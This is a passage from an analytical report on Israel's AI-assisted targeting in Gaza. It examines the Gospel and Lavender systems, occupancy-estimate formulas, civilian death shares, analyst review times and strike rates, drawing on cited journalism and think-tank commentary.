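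Seventeen soldiers and officials described what officers routinely did instead. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. Staff estimated from signals at cell towers how many phones were working in each sector, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to get the share of residents who had stayed. Officers then assumed that the residents of any one building had left at the same rate as the neighbourhood:

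expected occupants = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's residents still present

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), journalists saw the map in use at the southern command's headquarters in October 2023, with each section coloured by how much of its population had evacuated. At that point the military presented it as a way to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza, which is a much easier task than predicting who is inside one house.

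An example with invented numbers shows why. A sector had 2,000 working phones before the war and now has 300, so the model estimates that 15 percent of residents are still there. For a house that had 20 residents, that means three people. Under "Collateral Damage 5", officers may strike it. But half of the residents stayed, and 25 relatives from more dangerous districts moved in with them, so 35 people are inside. The 15 percent estimate may still be accurate for the sector as a whole, because most of the other houses are empty.

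Three officers pointed out to Kingsley that the model ignored people's habit of gathering in large groups during a war. It also depended on electricity and a working phone network, both of which often failed in Gaza, and a phone that seemed to be in one neighbourhood could be in the next. A soldier who used a similar formula on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza complained to The Washington Post that the formula ignored phones that were off and children who had none. The software there showed a green light when estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, which would be up to 50 people in a block with 200 prewar residents. A green light was enough to pass the building to a commander for a decision.

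The assumption is especially doubtful for operatives' homes. Aircraft were supposed to strike when the operative was inside, and his presence suggests that his household had not fled with the neighbours. The formula still applies the same percentage of remaining residents to his house as to every other house in the sector.

Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers last checked his location. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

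### The Malaka house

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Dozens of relatives had since joined them, and 52 people were crowded into the two lower floors. Two surviving brothers, who drew a family tree for Kingsley and his colleagues, counted at least 42 dead.

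Kingsley does not have the military's estimate for this house. He reasons that the formula would have produced an estimate of only a few people, because most of Zeitoun's residents had left. The house had 16 residents before the war, so the estimate could have exceeded 16 only if phone use in the sector had risen above its prewar level. The phone network had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so even an attempt to trace the residents' phones individually might have suggested that the house was empty.

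The word "exactly" is therefore wrong for a large part of the campaign. It is also hard to reconcile with another source in Abraham's article, who said that forces sometimes struck based on a phone's rough location to save time. The sources could know that a file contained a number, but not whether the number was right.

The claim that the military accepted civilian deaths in advance is better supported. An officer who approves a strike expected to kill 15 civilians has accepted about 15 deaths, and the order of 7 October allowed officers to do this for thousands of targets. But if the estimate was three and 40 people died, the officer did not knowingly accept the other 37. One source said that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that her death was "a price worth paying". That is true if the estimate included her, but it may be false if her family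 had moved in the week before.

The duty of precaution covers deaths that the estimate missed, and the military's record on precaution is poor. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise assessments, according to two US officials. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but internal assessments show little or no response for at least several weeks. The military also rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, eleven officers said, so it could hardly tell how far off its estimates were. It did not answer Kingsley's questions about the model, but it told The Washington Post that its data tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage.

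### The toll and the share of civilians

Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. By the truce in late November, Gaza's authorities had counted 14,800 dead. That count has since grown roughly fivefold. AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026) reported the health ministry's figure in June, and WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,640, with 175,947 injured since October 2023* (2026) reported the later figure by early November.

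Israeli officials long disputed the ministry's figures because Hamas runs the ministry. In January 2026, however, senior officers told Israeli reporters that they too estimated around 70,000 dead, not counting the missing (Ayyub, 2026, *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza*). A military spokesman replied that the reports "do not reflect official data" (The New Arab, 2026, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). The ministry's count is probably too low. A study in The Lancet estimated in January 2025 that the true toll might be about 40 percent higher, and most of the Malaka dead were missing from the official record because their bodies stayed under the rubble.

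The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians in its count. Abraham reported that women and children made up more than 67 percent of those killed by the time of the truce, and that the military believed it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. With a total of 14,800 dead, that estimate would mean that 80 to 93 percent were civilians, though the total did not include some militants whose bodies were in tunnels.

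In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, gave firmer numbers. It drew on a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence names 47,653 people as active members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025, the database recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, when the ministry's death toll was 53,000. If that toll includes all 8,900, about 83 percent of the dead were not on the list.

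The civilian share may be lower than 83 percent. The sources said the database leaves out fighters whom the military could not identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Civilian deaths missing from the total would raise the share. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, said in January 2025 that Israel had killed 20,000 militants, a number that intelligence sources consider inflated. Even with that number, civilians would make up about 62 percent of the same 53,000 deaths. The military did not dispute the findings at first, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without giving the correct ones.

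These shares cannot show that a particular strike was disproportionate, because they cover the whole war, including ground fighting, and the law judges each attack separately by what the commander expected. They also do not show that officers broke their own limits, since 83 percent is about five civilians for every fighter, and the order of 7 October allowed twenty.

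## The "factory": what the Gospel did and how far it explains the pace of bombing

Before the army could use its permission to bomb junior fighters at home, it had to find the homes. Abraham's sources described that search as factory work, done by people and software together. One of them, who had served in the Targets Administrative Division, told +972 Magazine that staff prepare targets automatically from a checklist, have "no time to delve deep into the target", and feel that their superiors judge them by how many they produce. The former intelligence officer who spoke of a "mass assassination factory" said that a human looks at every target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

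Others in the military used the same word. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch, had its own "AI factories", according to The Washington Post, and one former military leader used the phrase critically, saying "The man was replaced by the machine." The claim about pressure to produce targets had one quoted source in November 2023, but it is stronger now because five officers told Kingsley that the military encouraged many intelligence staff to propose a certain number each day.

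### From raw data to the target bank

The military created the Targets Administrative Division in 2019 because in earlier wars the air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Unit 8200 developed the Gospel, which won an innovation award in 2020. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in February 2021, championed the software. He had argued in a book published under a pen name that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets.

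That bottleneck was partly due to safeguards. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate a proposed target before it entered the target bank.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. It gives the fullest public account of the newer process:

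1. Drones, F-35 jets, satellites and underground seismic monitors supply data, as do intercepted communications. Soldiers can search this material in a shared store known as "the pool", and match it with phone numbers, social media profiles and lists of contacts.
2. Hundreds of algorithms, each built for a narrow purpose, look for patterns. One searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas uses to conceal digging for a buried rocket.
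3. The Gospel combines the algorithms' estimates and recommends a target, such as the coordinates of a tunnel or a rocket.
4. An intelligence analyst checks the recommendation and can reject it.
5. A senior officer enters the surviving target in the target bank.

A former officer said these tools let the military do a week's work in 30 minutes. Brumfiel reported that the military can then send the target to the air force and navy, or to ground commanders through a smartphone app called Pillar of Fire. The decision to strike, including the estimate of civilian deaths, is a separate step.

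Lavender is a separate system or database that rates or lists people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, whereas the Gospel chiefly recommends buildings and other sites. The military therefore has to link a name from Lavender to a location before it can bomb that location. Abraham's November 2023 article does not mention Lavender and credits the Gospel with recommending the homes of suspected operatives, so it may have attributed the work of two systems to one.

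Some of the algorithms had known faults. An internal audit found that software for processing Arabic failed to understand key slang words. Hamas operatives often said *batikh*, watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and at one stage the software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. After the 2021 war, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, found a different fault. The military had trained its AI on plenty of confirmed targets but had not kept the candidates that analysts rejected. Software trained this way has few examples of harmless buildings that look suspicious, and mistaking such a building for a target is the kind of error that matters most here. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel he hoped the military had since fixed this.

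### What the analyst's check amounted to

Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory around the clock. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took them from three minutes to five hours. That range covers both systems, so it does not show how long vetting a Gospel recommendation typically took.

Three minutes may be enough to confirm a rocket launcher on fresh drone footage, but not to establish who lives in a house, whether he is still an active fighter and who else is there. The short reviews are therefore most worrying for operatives' homes, the type of target that grew most when the rules changed.

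The number of staff does not fully explain the short reviews. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any moment, together they worked 2,400 hours a day, or six hours for each of 400 targets. This estimate is generous, since some of the soldiers had other jobs and analysts also spent time on recommendations they rejected. But it suggests that how commanders divided the time also mattered. Officials told Kingsley that several elite units had longer to find a few senior leaders, while most units, especially those attached to infantry divisions, had very little time to build long lists of low-ranking militants.

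Practice also varied from unit to unit, according to at least eight officers. Software commonly compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, an entry in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It also said that officers always verified the output of automated systems, and that AI was only a starting point.

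Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure become more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right, because life is easier "if we flow with the machine". If so, human review might catch few errors even if, as the military says, a person reviews every target.

Analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the intelligence reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a finding came from software or from a human analyst. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told The Washington Post, adding that even the person who prepared the report may not have known the difference. A commander who did not know that a finding was a software prediction had no reason to ask about the software's error rate.

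### Targets struck per day

The pace of bombing is easier to measure than the quality of the checks. +972 Magazine gives the number of targets Israel struck in each of its major operations in Gaza, and dividing each number by the length of the operation gives a daily average.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | about 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 188 |
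| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | about 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | about 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | about 429 |

The 2023 average is more than twice that of the fastest earlier operation and about three times that of 2021. The 2021 war, the first in which the military used the Gospel, was not unusually fast, since its average was lower than that of 2012.

The pace of bombing also fell during the 2023 war, which the average doesn't show. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day. Over the next 30 days it struck about 12,300, or 410 a day. By mid-December, Brumfiel reported, the military was striking as many as 250 a day. The bombing was fastest at the start, when the air force could still draw on the target bank it had built before the war.

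Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who has interviewed soldiers about Unit 8200's use of AI, calculated that the military was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. That rate can only describe short bursts, because two a minute for a whole day would be 2,880 targets, more than the military reported for the first five days combined.

### "100 targets in one day"

These figures all count targets struck. They leave out any targets the military generated but never attacked, and they do not show how many of the struck targets AI had found. Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, was talking about targets generated when he said that "the machine" had produced 100 new ones every day in the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year in Gaza at times in the past.

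Others have given much lower figures. A senior intelligence official described the unit's normal output since 2019 in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), and two other sources gave figures for AI's contribution to the 2021 strikes.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, quoted by +972 Magazine | 100 every day | New targets generated in the 2021 war | 100 |
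| A Unit 8200 commander, reported by The Washington Post | 450 | Targets hit in 2021 with the help of data science | about 41 |
| Brumfiel | about 200 | Targets struck in 2021 that came from the Gospel | about 18 |
| The Jerusalem Post | around 100 in 10 days | Targets found and approved in the unit's regular work | about 10 |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Kochavi said that half of the new targets were attacked, which would be about 550 over eleven days, close to the figure of 450. The figure of 200 may cover the Gospel alone, while the 450 may cover every data tool the military used. The official who spoke to The Jerusalem Post was describing weekly work, probably in peacetime.

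If the 2021 figures are right, AI contributed to between 13 and 30 percent of the 1,500 strikes. Kochavi may have counted candidates honestly, but his number is a poor guide to how many strikes AI made possible. He also moved within a few sentences from 100 targets "every day" to "100 targets in one day", and the second phrase could describe a single productive day.

### The 12,000 targets of 2 November

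On 2 November 2023 the military published a statement about the Gospel along with a figure of 12,000 targets. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center (2023), an Israeli research centre, recorded the same number that day as the total that Israeli forces had attacked since the war began. The Washington Post therefore probably overstated the announcement when it later wrote that the military had said the Gospel helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

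The military's other announcements fit this reading. On 1 November the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2023), had put the total at over 11,000 targets. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) for 8 November gave over 14,000, and its *Operational Update* gave over 15,000 two days later. Defense Mirror's *Over 12 000 Targets in Gaza Attacked IDF* quoted an air force post that credited the 12,000 to joint work by the Intelligence Division, the air force, the navy and the Southern Command. The number is a running total of all targets struck, including the 2,687 from the first five days, and nobody has published the share that AI found.

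That day, the senior official also told The Jerusalem Post that 90 percent of the targets hit through the combined work of AI and hundreds of intelligence staff were "being generated and struck in real-time". He was contrasting new targets with those on a list made in advance, and did not say that AI had found 90 percent of the targets.

### Why the targets did not run out

Intelligence sources told Abraham that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. He asked why it had not run out after nearly two months of much faster bombing, and wrote that the answer "may lie" in the Gospel.

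Later reporting supports much of this. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the prewar target bank within days, and that intelligence officers, under intense pressure to find new targets, then used automated systems to do so. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that AI had rapidly refilled the bank and let the campaign continue without interruption. The official's remark about real-time targets also fits, because it shows that by early November the prewar list was no longer the main source of targets.

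But the military already had the Gospel in 2021, and according to the same sources the military still ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days, so the software alone cannot explain the difference between the two wars. The military may have improved the software in between, and in 2023 it had hundreds of people working on new targets. The order of 7 October also allowed strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters and raised the number of civilians officers could endanger.

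That order greatly enlarged the pool of possible targets. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. At 410 strikes a day, a list of 30,000 would last 73 days, longer than the period Abraham was asking about. In practice, some members shared a home, and many moved or went underground. But under the old rules most of these men would not have been on the list, and even the best targeting software would have run short of permitted targets much sooner.

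The new rules would also have had less effect without automation, because the military still had to find the men. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a vague tip placing a junior Hamas member somewhere near a small "green and orange wall". Before 2019 nobody would have followed it up, because analysts spent their time on senior commanders, but the new tools made the search worthwhile. Automation may even have made relaxing the rules more attractive, as some people who spoke to The Washington Post argued.

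It is still unknown how much of the pace was due to AI. Even if the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day throughout, the rate Kochavi gave, and the military had struck them all, they would have made up less than a quarter of the 15,000 targets hit. The system may have been much faster by 2023, but no published number shows this. Some targets came from infantry on the ground after the invasion began. Half the targets struck in the first five days were power targets, and planners could find a link to Hamas in almost any tower. Reports to commanders did not separate AI findings from human ones, so the military itself might have to go back through analysts' records to count the targets that came from AI.

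On this evidence, looser rules made many more people and places eligible for attack, and automated tools helped the military find them fast enough to keep bombing after its prewar target bank ran low. Bombing was fastest in the opening days, when it depended much less on new targets from the Gospel, though the Targets Administrative Division had been using AI to fill the bank since 2019.

### Sylvia's doubts and his reassessment

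In his first commentary for RUSI, Sylvia questioned whether the Gospel could produce finished targets. To do so, it would have to take in data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, combine them with existing records and perhaps estimate civilian deaths. He thought that was far beyond any comparable system used by other militaries. He also doubted that commanders would trust software that reportedly did not explain its choices, and expected them to demand so much cross-checking that they would lose part of the time saved. He argued that the software much more likely sorted intelligence and marked areas of interest, and that humans created the actual targets.

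He based his argument on what militaries usually do and had no inside evidence. The Washington Post later described a process that lies between his version and the "factory". The algorithms produce coordinates, which is more than he expected, but an analyst and a senior officer are supposed to deal with each target before it enters the bank.

Nearly nine months into the war, Sylvia returned to the subject in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Later reports, especially on Lavender, had challenged many of his assumptions. He now thought the number of strikes supported the view that humans were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each target. He concluded that Israel had used AI "to expand and expedite its target cycle" rather than to refine it. He added that the facts were still contested and that nobody could settle them without full access to the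 military's systems.

His change of mind is significant because he began as a sceptic. But the number of strikes is weaker evidence than he suggests, since hundreds of staff, a stock of old targets and permissive rules could also explain it. In both commentaries he held humans responsible for the results, whatever the software did.

### The claim that the tools spare civilians

The military says the same technology protects civilians. In its statement of 2 November, a senior intelligence official said that the Gospel allowed precise strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". The military later told The Washington Post that the better staff can compile information, the more accurate the process becomes. This is plausible for a single strike, because an analyst who has the right satellite image and intercept side by side is less likely to pick the wrong building. Mimran, who thinks Western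 armies must adopt such tools, called them a game-changer for pace but did not think they were one for quality.

Even if the military is right about each strike, the total harm can rise. As an invented example, if better intelligence cut the average from four civilian deaths per strike to two, while faster target production raised the number of strikes from 100 to 400 a day, daily civilian deaths would double from 400 to 800. Misztal's answer to this kind of objection, which The Washington Post printed in the war's fifteenth month, is that finding an enemy's forces faster makes a war shorter and so less deadly overall.
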